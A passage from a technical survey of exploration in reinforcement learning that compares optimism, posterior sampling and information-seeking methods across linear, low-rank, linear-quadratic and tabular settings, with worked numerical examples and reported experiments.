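These algorithms are impractical as written, even with a good oracle. With 5 rooms, 4 actions and 20 steps, Rohatgi and Foster's episodic algorithm trains 7,600 pair predictors in addition to its policies. Its analysis also requires a mean squared error below $10^{-20}$, which no one could expect from a network trained on images.

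When Rohatgi and Foster wrote in early 2025, the known algorithms for learning in low-rank MDPs from ordinary episodes needed a min-max oracle. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) has since given an optimistic actor-critic method and measures its computation by the number of calls to supervised-learning oracles.

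## Conditions under which efficient exploration has been recovered

Researchers have found fast algorithms for several classes of large problems that the hardness proofs do not cover. These classes are special cases of linear Bellman completeness, where value iteration keeps linear value functions linear. The algorithms all have to avoid the usual exploration bonuses, which would make the value functions nonlinear.

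### Random rewards when every direction is reachable

The first of these algorithms, FRANCIS, uses random rewards in place of bonuses. Zanette, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration*, designed it to explore without using the real rewards at all. It works through the episode one step at a time. To explore step $h$, it does the following in each of many episodes:

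1. It draws random weights $\xi$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance proportional to $\Lambda_h^{-1}$, so the weights tend to be large in directions with few data.
2. It sets the reward at step $h$ to $\phi^\top\xi$ and all earlier rewards to zero.
3. It plans for this reward with least-squares value iteration (LSVI), using its data on the earlier steps, and follows the plan.

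For example, suppose three actions lead to states with features $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the agent has rarely tried the last two. The agent goes to $(1, 1)$ if the random weight on the second feature is positive and to $(1, -1)$ if it is negative. A fixed linear bonus could favour only one of these states, but random rewards favour each half the time. Because every random reward is linear, the regressions stay valid.

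FRANCIS needs every direction in feature space to be reachable. Zanette and colleagues measure this by

$$\nu = \min_h \min_{\|\theta\| = 1} \max_\pi \left| \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi_h(s_h,a_h)]^\top \theta \right|,$$

which is how far the average features can extend in the hardest direction under the best policy for reaching it. The average makes this a demanding condition. In the earlier two-step example, action B led to $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ equally often, so $x$ averages zero under every policy. There $\nu$ is zero, even though the agent can easily visit both states.

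When total reward is at most 1, FRANCIS needs about $d^3H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but the guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $\nu/\sqrt{d}$. Even if a larger error would be acceptable, the guarantee therefore requires about $d^4H^3/\nu^2$ episodes. With $d = 10$ features, $H = 20$ steps and $\nu = 0.01$, that is 800 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Once exploration ends, LSVI can reuse the data to compute a near-optimal policy for any linear reward function of bounded size.

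### Bonuses that stay linear after a backup

In *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) dropped the reachability condition and kept local optimism. Their method is fast only when there are few actions.

Golowich and Moitra start from linear Bellman completeness, which guarantees that, for any weights $w$, the average of $\max_a \phi(s',a)^\top w$ over the next state $s'$ is linear in the current features. Sums, differences and averages of such maxima therefore have the same property, and they call these functions Bellman-linear. If a bonus is built only from these functions, planning can propagate it backwards without making the regressions misspecified.

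The simplest bonus of this kind averages over random weights:

$$b(s) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\Lambda^{-1})}\left[\max_a \phi(s,a)^\top w\right].$$

With two actions whose features differ by $\Delta$, the bonus equals $\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Delta}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is the usual bonus formula applied to the difference in features. In a state with only one action the bonus is zero, which is reasonable because the agent can't choose wrongly there.

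This bonus still needs a cap. At each step it must cover the regression error, which grows with the later bonuses because the regression targets include them. If each bonus had to be twice the sum of all later ones, the first bonus in a 20-step episode would be about 775 million times the last. LSVI-UCB prevents this growth by capping values at $H$, but a Bellman-linear function is generally no longer Bellman-linear once capped.

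Golowich and Moitra therefore build the cap itself out of maxima. For two weight vectors $u$ and $v$, they use

$$\max_a \phi(s,a)^\top u + \max_a \phi(s,a)^\top v - \max_a \phi(s,a)^\top (u+v).$$

With two actions, the expression equals $(|p| + |q| - |p+q|)/2$, where $p$ is the difference between the actions' scores under $u$ and $q$ is the difference under $v$. If $p$ and $q$ have opposite signs, this is the smaller of $|p|$ and $|q|$. For example, $p = 50$ and $q = -1$ give $(50 + 1 - 49)/2 = 1$. So $u$ can carry a large bonus for poorly explored directions while $v$ limits its size. If $p$ and $q$ have the same sign, the expression is zero, so the bonus sums the expression over both signs of $u$ and $v$.

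With more actions, $u$ and $v$ have to point in directions that depend on the state, but a Bellman-linear bonus must use the same weights in every state. The algorithm therefore averages over random directions. The chance that a random direction is close enough to the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of actions $A$, so the bonus has to grow by the same factor. The episode count and running time are both $(HdA/\varepsilon)^{O(A)}$. With 10 features, 20 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and an exponent of exactly $A$, this is 16 million for two actions and $10^{20}$ for five. Golowich and Moitra call the exponential dependence on $A$ unusual and leave open whether it is necessary.

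### Deterministic transitions

If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, only the rewards and the starting state are random. Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2024), in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, use this to make value iteration optimistic by adding random noise only in directions on which the agent has no data. The noise therefore doesn't change the estimates for well-known actions, which keeps errors from growing exponentially.

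Mhammedi and colleagues point out that this method relies on a strong oracle, which must find the highest value of a linear function over all states and actions. For a robot with a camera, the oracle would have to search every possible image, including ones the robot has never seen. LSVI-UCB only has to compare the actions available in a given state.

The algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues needs only that comparison and uses no optimism. It first builds a policy cover, which here means a small set of policies whose features span every direction that any policy can reach with more than negligible probability. For each step of the episode in turn, it does the following:

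1. It records the subspace of features that its policies have reached so far at this step.
2. For each direction $\theta$ at right angles to this subspace, it invents the reward $\phi^\top\theta$ and plans to make it as high as possible, then as low as possible. The planning uses data from the cover it has already built for earlier steps.
3. It runs the resulting policies. If the features fall outside the subspace often enough, it adds a policy to the cover and a direction to the subspace.
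4. It moves on when no direction produces a new policy. With $d$ features, this happens after at most $d$ additions.

Suppose one of a robot's features is its speed, and the robot has stood still under every policy so far. The algorithm rewards speed and checks whether the planned policy makes the robot move. If the robot still doesn't move, no other policy can do much better, and the algorithm can safely ignore speed. FRANCIS has no guarantee in this case, because it requires every direction to be reachable.

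Determinism makes the planning in the second step exact. The invented rewards and the next states contain no noise, so least squares gives the right value for every direction in the cover, and no errors carry over to the next step.

The real rewards are noisy, and a cover that only spans the space can magnify the noise. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.01)$ span the plane, but $(0, 1)$ is 100 times their difference, so an error in either estimate grows a hundredfold. The algorithm therefore also looks for a barycentric spanner, a set of $d$ policies whose average features can be combined, with coefficients between $-2$ and $2$, to give those of any other policy up to a small error. The algorithm runs these policies many times, estimates the weights of the immediate rewards by regression, and then plans as if the estimated rewards were exact.

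Estimating immediate rewards also avoids the assumption that bounded value functions have bounded weights, which both FRANCIS and Golowich and Moitra's method make. A value function's weights can grow very large as an algorithm works backward through an episode, even when the values stay small.

The whole procedure takes polynomial time if the agent can list its actions. But with 10 features, 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the settings in the proof require more than $8 \times 10^{17}$ episodes to test one candidate policy.

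The general problem, with random transitions and many actions, seems to remain unsolved as of December 2026. One obstacle is states that the agent can hardly ever reach. In a Block MDP, an algorithm can treat such states as ending the episode, which changes the value of any policy very little. Under linear Bellman completeness, doing this can make the backups nonlinear, so the algorithm cannot ignore these states, and small gaps in its cover at one step can grow at the next.

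### Linear values for every policy

Policy iteration, an alternative to value iteration, repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves it. It suits problems where the values of every policy are linear in the known features, a condition called linear $Q^\pi$ realizability. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Frozen Policy Iteration* that this condition has the practical advantage that adding features never breaks it. Adding features can break linear Bellman completeness because it enlarges the set of linear functions whose backups must be linear.

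The earlier efficient algorithms rely on a simulator, which Ke and colleagues do without when transitions are deterministic. Their agent treats an action as covered if $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, the quantity in the usual bonus, is below a threshold. It then follows three rules:

- In a state with an uncovered action, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.
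- After each episode, it finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action and records the total reward from that step onwards. It discards the rest of the episode.
- Once every action in a state is covered, it freezes its choice in that state for good.

In policy iteration, a recorded total often becomes outdated when the policy changes, because it depends on what the agent did later in the episode. Here, every state after the recorded step was already frozen, so the total stays valid for all later policies.

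The agent never plans a route to an uncovered state, but because values are linear, it can still succeed at tasks such as the boat game. Changing the agent's choice in an uncovered state affects none of the recorded totals, because the recorded episodes passed only through frozen states. Since values are linear and the records determine the weights well, the change also hardly affects the value of any covered action. So if a covered action leads to an uncovered state, the choice there can make little difference.

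The regret after $K$ episodes is about $dH^3\sqrt{K}$. With 10 features and 20 steps, this falls below the largest possible loss only after 16 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ke and colleagues also tested a simplified version on two standard balancing tasks, CartPole and InvertedPendulum, where freezing improved its performance. Random transitions remain an open problem for this method, because one episode can stay within frozen states while others from the same starting point leave them.

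### An actor-critic method for low-rank MDPs

In a low-rank MDP, the agent also has to learn the features. Huang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, compare three oracles that algorithms for these processes use:

- Policy evaluation estimates the values of a fixed policy in a given model.
- Policy planning estimates the optimal values in a given model.
- Constrained planning estimates the highest optimal values in any model that fits the data, as global optimism requires.

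Policy evaluation, policy planning and constrained planning can be compared by how much supervised learning each needs. The best method known for policy evaluation needs one regression with an error of about $\varepsilon^2/H$. For policy planning, it needs $H$ regressions with an error of about $\varepsilon^2(AC)^{-2H}$, where $C \ge 1$ is smaller when the training data cover the process better. With $A = 5$ actions, $H = 20$ steps and $C = 1$, the factor $(AC)^{-2H}$ is about $10^{-28}$. Constrained planning needs the same accuracy as policy planning and multiplies the number of regressions by a factor exponential in $d^2$. These are upper bounds, so methods that need less supervised learning may exist.

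Their algorithm, Opt-AC, is an actor-critic method, in which a "critic" estimates values and an "actor" uses them to improve the policy. It assumes that the agent knows the reward function. Each round has four parts:

1. The agent fits a model of the transitions to its data by maximum likelihood. The model includes learned features $\hat\phi$.
2. It adds the bonus $3H \min\{\alpha\sqrt{\hat\phi^\top\hat\Lambda^{-1}\hat\phi},\, 1\}$ to the reward at every step but the last, where $\alpha$ depends on the confidence level.
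3. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, the critic evaluates the policy already chosen for the later steps, using the learned model and the bonuses, and caps every value at the number of steps left. The actor then picks the action with the highest value.
4. It collects new episodes, following the new policy up to a chosen step and then taking two random actions.

Huang and colleagues call the critic's part truncated policy evaluation. The cap is harmless here because in a low-rank model the average of any function of the next state is linear in the features. The backward pass is a form of planning, but its errors add over the steps instead of multiplying.

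With $N$ candidate models, Opt-AC needs about $H^5d^3A^2\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, fewer than the best earlier bound by a factor of $d$. For $d=10$ features, $A=5$ actions, $H=20$ steps and a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 8 trillion times $\ln N$ episodes. Even if $C$ were 1, the regressions would need an excess squared error of about $10^{-10}$.

This result is consistent with the cryptographic lower bound for low-rank MDPs because that bound applies to learners with a weaker oracle. The weaker oracle predicts a number from a single observation, whereas Opt-AC fits the probability of the entire next observation. Opt-AC must also be able to simulate its learned models from a starting distribution that covers the states the optimal policy would reach in them. Presumably at least one of these requirements is infeasible in the processes used to prove the lower bound.

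Coverage can itself be a strong requirement. Huang and colleagues suggest sampling uniformly from a bounded state space. If the states are images from a robot's camera, a uniformly random image almost never looks like a real scene, so $C$ would be enormous.

They also ran experiments on Gym, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. The baseline was soft actor-critic, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method. The table shows final scores (higher is better) on four of the six tasks, as means and standard deviations over four runs.

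| Task | Soft actor-critic | Learned features, no bonus | Learned features and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2081 ± 465 | 2701 ± 663 | 1910 ± 422 |
| HalfCheetah | 4994 ± 99 | 6152 ± 657 | 6454 ± 479 |
| Hopper | 1316 ± 740 | 1449 ± 598 | 1431 ± 538 |
| Reacher | −4.81 ± 0.19 | −5.75 ± 0.85 | −3.86 ± 0.18 |

On the other two tasks, all three methods scored about the same. Huang and colleagues write that the bonus consistently helps in environments such as Ant and HalfCheetah, but on Ant the version with the bonus had the lowest score of the three. The bonus's benefit is large compared with the variation between runs only on Reacher. The experiments are also weak evidence about Opt-AC itself, because they update the policy as soft actor-critic does instead of using the backward pass in the proof.

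### Linear-quadratic control

Exploration turned out to be much easier in linear-quadratic control, a standard model for steering physical systems such as drones. The state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ are vectors, and the system moves according to

$$s_{t+1} = F s_t + G a_t + \text{noise}.$$

The cost of each step is a quadratic function of the state and the action. The agent knows this function but not the matrices $F$ and $G$. If it knew them, it could easily compute the best controller, which sets the action to a fixed linear function of the state.

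In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári applied global optimism to this problem. Their agent keeps a confidence set for $F$ and $G$ and acts on the pair with the lowest predicted long-run cost. The regret after $T$ steps grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but finding that pair is a non-convex problem. *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only $\sqrt{T}$ Regret* (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm with regret of this order. An efficient method from 2018 had regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

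Cohen and colleagues made the optimistic step convex by changing the variables. Their agent searches for the matrix $X$ of long-run average products of the entries of $z = (s, a)$, rather than for a controller and a model. The average cost is linear in $X$, and the condition that $X$ is consistent with the dynamics is also linear when $F$ and $G$ are known. The agent uses estimates of $F$ and $G$, and allows for their uncertainty by relaxing this condition by an amount proportional to the average of $z^\top\Lambda^{-1}z$, which is the square of the linear-bandit bonus up to a constant. This average is also linear in $X$, so the search is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

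Simchowitz and Foster showed in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) that optimism is unnecessary in the online linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem. Their agent computes the best controller for its estimated model and adds random noise to the actions. Its regret over $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

A rough calculation shows why noise is enough. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $\sigma^2 T$ to the total cost over $T$ steps and lets the agent estimate the system with a squared error of about $1/(\sigma^2 T)$. The cost curve is flat near the best controller, so a small estimation error adds only its square to the cost of each step, or about $1/\sigma^2$ over $T$ steps. The sum $\sigma^2 T + 1/\sigma^2$ is smallest when $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives a total of $2\sqrt{T}$. In the earlier calculation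 for an agent that learns first and acts afterwards, the loss was proportional to the error itself, and the regret was of order $T^{2/3}$. Noise also pushes the system in every direction, so the agent doesn't have to find a long sequence of correct moves, as it did in the boat game.

### Requirements of each method

Half of the methods in this section explore without optimism. The table lists what each method requires beyond the basic condition in the first column.

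| Problem | Method | Extra requirement | Uses optimism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bellman completeness | FRANCIS | Every feature direction reachable on average | No, random rewards |
| Linear Bellman completeness | Golowich and Moitra | Few actions | Yes, local bonuses |
| Linear Bellman completeness | Wu and colleagues | Deterministic transitions and an oracle that searches all states and actions | Yes, through random noise |
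| Linear Bellman completeness | Mhammedi and colleagues | Deterministic transitions | No, policy cover |
| Linear values for every policy | Frozen Policy Iteration | Deterministic transitions | No, tries uncovered actions |
| Low-rank MDP | Opt-AC | Known rewards, an oracle for fitting models and a sampling distribution with good coverage | Yes, local bonuses |
| Linear-quadratic control | Cohen and colleagues | A starting controller that keeps the system stable | Yes, global optimism |
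| Linear-quadratic control | Simchowitz and Foster | A starting controller that keeps the system stable | No, random noise |

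## Optimism compared with posterior sampling and with seeking information

Several of the methods above explore by adding random noise where data are scarce. In posterior sampling, the oldest rule of this kind, the randomness reflects the agent's uncertainty about the model. The agent starts with a prior and updates it to a posterior, the probability of each possible model given the data so far. It then draws one model from the posterior and acts optimally for that model. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, so researchers also call it Thompson sampling.

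In a bandit, posterior sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one. In the UCB1 example, arm A has an average reward of 0.6 over 90 pulls, and arm B has an average of 0.4 over 10. UCB1 would pull B 25 times in a row if the averages stayed the same. With a uniform prior on each arm's mean, B has about an 11% chance of being the better arm, so posterior sampling pulls it about once in nine rounds.

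PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning) applies the rule to decision processes. Before each episode, the agent draws a model with rewards and transition probabilities for every state and action. It computes the best policy for that model by value iteration and follows it until the episode ends. Keeping one model for the whole episode is important. In the boat game, an agent whose model has treasure in the chest keeps trying to move right. If it drew a new model on every row, it could stop heading for the chest halfway down.

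### The box argument

Osband and Van Roy argued in 2017 that posterior sampling learns faster than the optimistic algorithms of the time, and that optimistic algorithms could match it only if they were no longer computationally efficient.

Their argument begins with how optimistic algorithms limit the computation needed for planning. UCRL2 has a separate confidence set for each state-action pair, so it can choose the best case for each pair independently. Together, these sets form a box. With two unknown quantities, the box is a rectangle, but the plausible combinations fill an ellipse, because two independent estimates are rarely both far off in the same direction. The optimistic plan uses a corner of the box, where every estimate is wrong in the agent's favour. With $S$ independent estimates, the corner is too far out by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$.

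An optimistic agent could avoid the corners by searching the ellipse instead. But then the best case for one pair depends on the choices for all the others, so the agent can no longer plan pair by pair. Osband and Van Roy expected such a search to be intractable. This is the weakest step in the argument, because their evidence came from linear bandits, where optimising over an ellipsoid can be NP-hard, and they left the question open for finite decision processes.

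Posterior sampling avoids the search. A random draw seldom has all its errors in the same direction, and planning for it takes no more computation than planning for a known process. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) notes that in linear bandits whose options form a polytope, the agent only has to solve a linear programme. In the problem with 100 switches and no amounts for pairs, the agent draws 100 amounts and turns on the switches whose amounts are positive. With amounts for pairs, finding the best setting is hard even for a known model, so posterior sampling has no advantage.

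### Adding up uncertainty over time

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which bonuses add up to too much optimism. An agent chooses between two roads. The high road gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 afterwards, and the agent knows this. The low road has $\tau$ steps with unknown average rewards. The agent's beliefs about these averages are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\tau}$.

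The variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the low road's total value is

$$\sqrt{\tau \times \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau}} = \varepsilon.$$

An agent with a bonus at every step adds the standard deviations instead. Its total bonus is

$$c \times \tau \times \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\tau}} = c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\tau},$$

where $c$ sets the degree of optimism.

Suppose $\tau = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $c = 1$. The uncertainty is 0.02 per step and 0.2 in total, so the low road would have to be five standard deviations better than expected to match the high road. PSRL therefore takes the low road in only about one episode in 3.5 million. The optimistic agent takes it because the bonuses add up to 2.0.

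A smaller $c$ does not solve the problem. With $c = 0.1$, the bonus is right for a road of 100 steps. But if the low road has a single uncertain step and $\varepsilon = 2$, it has a 31% chance of being better, and its bonus is only 0.2, so the agent never tries it.

The same error occurs when an action can lead to many states. If 100 next states are equally likely and the value of each has an independent uncertainty of 2, the uncertainty in their average value is 0.2, but an agent that averages the bonuses of the next states still gets 2.

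### Why sampling can replace optimism in the proof

*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) gave the first regret bound for PSRL, which had been only a heuristic since 2000. The bound is on Bayesian regret, the average regret over processes drawn from the agent's prior.

In the proof for UCB1, optimism guarantees that the value the agent predicts is at least the true optimal value. A sampled model has no such guarantee, but it is right on average. Given the data, the true process $M^*$ and the sampled model $M_k$ have the same distribution, so their optimal values have the same expectation. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for $M_k$, then

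$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_{M^*} - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k} - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\right],$$

where the subscripts show which process each value refers to. The left side is the expected regret of an episode. The right side compares one policy's predicted and actual values, and this gap shrinks as the agent collects data along the policy's path.

A posterior sampling agent never computes confidence sets, which appear only in the proof. Russo and Van Roy conclude that its Bayesian regret depends on the best possible confidence sets, whereas an optimistic agent's regret depends on the sets it uses. For decision processes, Osband and Van Roy showed that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the bound for any optimistic algorithm with a proof of the standard form, even if that algorithm is computationally intractable.

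They also proved a bound of $H\sqrt{SAT}$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, for a standard family of priors. The earlier bound was $HS\sqrt{AT}$, which is ten times as large with 100 states. They conjectured that the true rate is $\sqrt{HSAT}$.

Bayesian regret is a weaker standard than worst-case regret, since an agent can do well on average and badly in processes that are unlikely under its prior. But Russo and Van Roy show that a slightly wrong prior does limited harm, since the regret is at most ten times the Bayesian bound if no possibility's true probability is more than ten times its prior probability.

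### UCRL2 and PSRL in simulation

Osband and colleagues compared the two algorithms on RiverSwim, a chain of six states. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds and leads to a small reward. Swimming right often fails, but the far end has a much larger reward. They also used randomly generated processes with 10 states and 5 actions. The table shows the average total regret over 10,000 steps.

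| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random processes, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random processes, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The random processes came from PSRL's prior, which gave it an advantage. PSRL still had 18 to 34 times less regret on RiverSwim, which did not come from that prior.

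In 2017 Osband and Van Roy measured how learning time grows with the size of the problem. They used chains of $N$ states and $N$ steps, with $N$ up to 100, in which only moving right at every step earns a positive expected reward. The regret bounds suggest that learning time grows like $N^5$ for UCRL2 and, if Osband and Van Roy's conjecture is right, like $N^3$ for PSRL. The measurements matched these rates almost exactly. At those rates, going from 10 states to 100 multiplies the learning time by 100,000 for UCRL2 and by 1,000 for PSRL.

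These are large differences, but UCRL2 has unusually loose confidence sets. The experiments are stronger evidence against UCRL2 than against optimism.

### Replies on behalf of optimism

UCBVI, co-written by Osband, appeared in the same year. It is a fast optimistic algorithm that uses tighter bounds than UCRL2 and needs only ordinary planning. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, its worst-case regret is about $\sqrt{HSAT}$ once $T$ is large. Osband and Van Roy had only conjectured this rate for PSRL, and only on average over a prior.

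The road example still applies to UCBVI, which also adds a separate bonus at each step and would overrate the low road if it had to learn the rewards too. This is consistent with its near-optimal worst-case regret, because the bound concerns the hardest processes and an algorithm can meet it while wasting effort on easier ones. PSRL may therefore do better in practice. *ReversedQ* (Miskala-Dinç and Prins, 2026) cites tests by Tiapkin and colleagues in which PSRL can outperform UCBVI.

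It took longer to prove a near-optimal worst-case bound for a randomised method. Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, did so with randomised value functions, which add noise to the value estimates instead of drawing a model from a posterior. Before each episode, their algorithm, SSR, draws a single number $z$ from a standard normal distribution and plans with

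$$Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') + \sigma_h(s,a)\,z,$$

where $\sigma_h$ shrinks with the number of tries, like a bonus. When $z$ is positive the agent is optimistic everywhere, and when $z$ is negative it is pessimistic everywhere. Earlier methods drew separate noise for each state, action and step. Those draws partly cancel over an episode, so the noise had to be larger to make the agent explore enough.

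But sampling looked better than optimism in the road example because of this cancellation. Suppose SSR's noise on each of the 100 steps has a scale of 0.02. With one shared draw $z$, the total noise is $2.0z$, so the agent takes the low road whenever $z$ exceeds 0.5, which happens in 31% of episodes. SSR gets its worst-case guarantee by adding up uncertainties as an optimistic agent does.

Linear bandits have a similar trade-off. Posterior sampling has a Bayesian regret of about $d\sqrt{T}$, but the known worst-case proofs widen the posterior by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which raises the regret by the same factor. Hamidi and Bayati proved in 2020 that some widening is necessary in general, because regret can otherwise grow linearly. Dani and colleagues' confidence set with flat faces also raises regret by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, so these two fast methods have similar worst-case guarantees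 on a polytope.

Tong Zhang traced the weakness of ordinary posterior sampling to a lack of optimism. In some problems, it is too slow to try actions that have looked poor so far. Zhang's "feel-good" Thompson sampling (2021) multiplies the posterior probability of each model by a factor that grows with the highest reward the model predicts. This gives worst-case guarantees for a broad range of problems, but the adjusted distribution can be much harder to sample from.

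In large problems, neither optimism nor posterior sampling can be applied exactly. Xiong and colleagues note that upper confidence bounds are usually infeasible for neural networks, and that exact posterior sampling may also be impossible in complex settings. Engineers instead approximate the posterior, for example with an ensemble of networks. Russo and Van Roy add that even specifying a sensible prior can be hard for complicated models.

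### Comparisons from 2026

Miskala-Dinç and Prins tested two versions of Q-learning with posterior sampling. They scored each on a scale where 0% is the reward of a random policy and 100% is that of the best policy. On a combination lock, where one wrong action ruins the episode, the existing method, RandomizedQ, scored 9.5% and their modification, ReversedQ, scored 78.8%. Halving the initial value estimates alone raised RandomizedQ's score to 47.4%. The original estimates were twice the highest possible reward because the regret proof relies on the higher values.

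The experiment did not include an optimistic algorithm, so it does not show which principle is better. It does show that caution added for a proof can severely slow learning in posterior sampling too. RandomizedQ is also partly optimistic, since it acts on the highest of several sampled values.

Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, compared optimism and posterior sampling with a method that seeks information. The goal was to identify the best policy in as few episodes as possible, and rewards earned along the way did not count. In each episode, their algorithm, PIPS, does the following:

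1. It computes the best policy for the average of its data.
2. It draws models from a widened posterior until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal. This model is the challenger.
3. It explores where the challenger and the data disagree most, as measured by the KL divergence.

Kone and Jamieson prove that, as the allowed probability of error goes to zero, PIPS needs the fewest episodes possible for each process. They compared it with PSRL, SSR and an optimistic algorithm based on UCBVI in three environments. PIPS's advantage was largest in the environment where the best first action rarely leads to certain states, while worse first actions always do. The agent has to learn what to do in those states, but algorithms that pursue reward avoid the worse actions that reliably lead there.

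In that environment, PSRL and the optimistic algorithm failed because both choose policies that might be the best. PIPS combines their techniques but pursues a different goal. It uses a posterior to identify what is still uncertain and optimistic bonuses to plan how to reach it.

### When the most informative action is a bad one

Agents that seek reward can have the same problem, even with unlimited computation. Suppose one of 1,000 arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. One extra arm gives a reward of $i/10{,}000$, where $i$ is the number of the winning arm, so a reward of 0.0437 means that arm 437 is the winner.

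An optimistic agent knows these rules but never pulls the extra arm, because that arm's reward is at most 0.1 and any untried ordinary arm could still give 1. It tries the ordinary arms one by one and wastes 499.5 pulls on average. Posterior sampling does no better, because an ordinary arm is best in every model it can draw. An agent that pulls the extra arm once loses about 0.95 in reward on that pull and chooses the best arm every time afterward.

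The bandit that Brukhim and colleagues constructed also has a hint that an optimistic agent ignores, but using that hint requires solving a hard search problem, whereas here the agent only has to read a number. Optimism fails because the agent chooses actions by how good they might be and ignores what it would learn from them.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, found the same weakness in a linear bandit with only three arms. In one version of their example, the rewards have normal noise with variance 1, and the unknown weights are $\theta = (1, 0)$:

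| Arm | Features | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0.9999, 0.0016) | 0.9999 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 |

B would be better than A if the second weight were above 1/16. Pulling C measures that weight directly. About $512 \ln T$ pulls, each adding 1 to the regret, are enough to determine whether the weight is above 1/16.

An optimistic agent with a typical confidence set stops pulling C after about $8 \ln T$ pulls, because by then it has ruled out C as the best arm. It must then learn the second weight from B, where that weight has almost no effect on the reward. This takes about $200$ million $\times \ln T$ pulls. Each pull adds only 0.0001 to the regret, but the total is nearly $20{,}000 \ln T$, almost 40 times the regret of the better strategy. The ratio grows without bound as B moves closer to A. Lattimore and Szepesvári argue that Thompson sampling fails in the same way.

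The result is about the very long run. Confusing A with B adds at most 0.0001 to the regret per round, so for roughly the first 90 million rounds, ignoring the difference adds less regret than pulling C to detect it. The full 40-fold gap appears only after more than four billion rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári say that both optimism and Thompson sampling are close to optimal in the worst case. They also gave an algorithm that reaches the lowest possible long-run regret by computing how often to pull each arm, but they call it "extraordinarily naive" and say that their analysis is far from showing that it is optimal over finite times.

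Later work made such planning more practical. *Experimental Design for Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits* (Wagenmaker, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2020) studies problems such as finding the fastest route through a network, where the agent chooses a combination of parts and sees a noisy reward for each part. In each phase, the paper's algorithm finds the set of pulls with the lowest estimated regret that would measure the gaps between options to a chosen accuracy. It needs only a subroutine that finds the best combination for known rewards, so it never has to list all the combinations. The paper proves that, in one family of problems with about $m$ parts, the algorithm's regret is smaller than optimism's by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$ in the long run.

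### Putting a price on information

The decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced in 2021, weighs regret against information in a general way. Let $\hat M$ be the agent's current estimate of the world, which may be a mixture of models. The coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\hat M) = \min_p \max_M\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\left[V_M^* - V_M^\pi - \gamma\, D^2\big(M(\pi), \hat M(\pi)\big)\right].$$

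The agent chooses a probability distribution $p$ over policies, and an adversary then picks the worst possible model $M$. The difference $V_M^* - V_M^\pi$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ if $M$ is true. The squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ measures how different the observations from $\pi$ would be under $M$ and under the estimated model $\hat M$. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight on this information relative to regret. A low coefficient means that whenever the agent's choice would lead to high regret, it would also reveal the error in the estimate.

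The agent can keep total regret over $T$ rounds below about

$$T \times \max_{\hat M} \mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\hat M) + \gamma \times (\text{total estimation error}),$$

where the estimation error is about $\ln N$ for $N$ possible models. Foster and colleagues also used the coefficient to prove a lower bound for every algorithm. The two bounds can differ by roughly the cost of estimating the model.

In the bandit with 1,000 arms, suppose the estimate gives every arm the same chance of being the winner. Without the extra arm, the agent can do no better than pick an arm at random, which usually reveals very little, so $\gamma$ must be at least 340 before the information outweighs the regret. With the extra arm, a $\gamma$ of about 0.5 is enough, because a single pull of that arm tells all the models apart. The coefficient therefore reflects the value of the extra arm, which an optimistic agent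 would miss.

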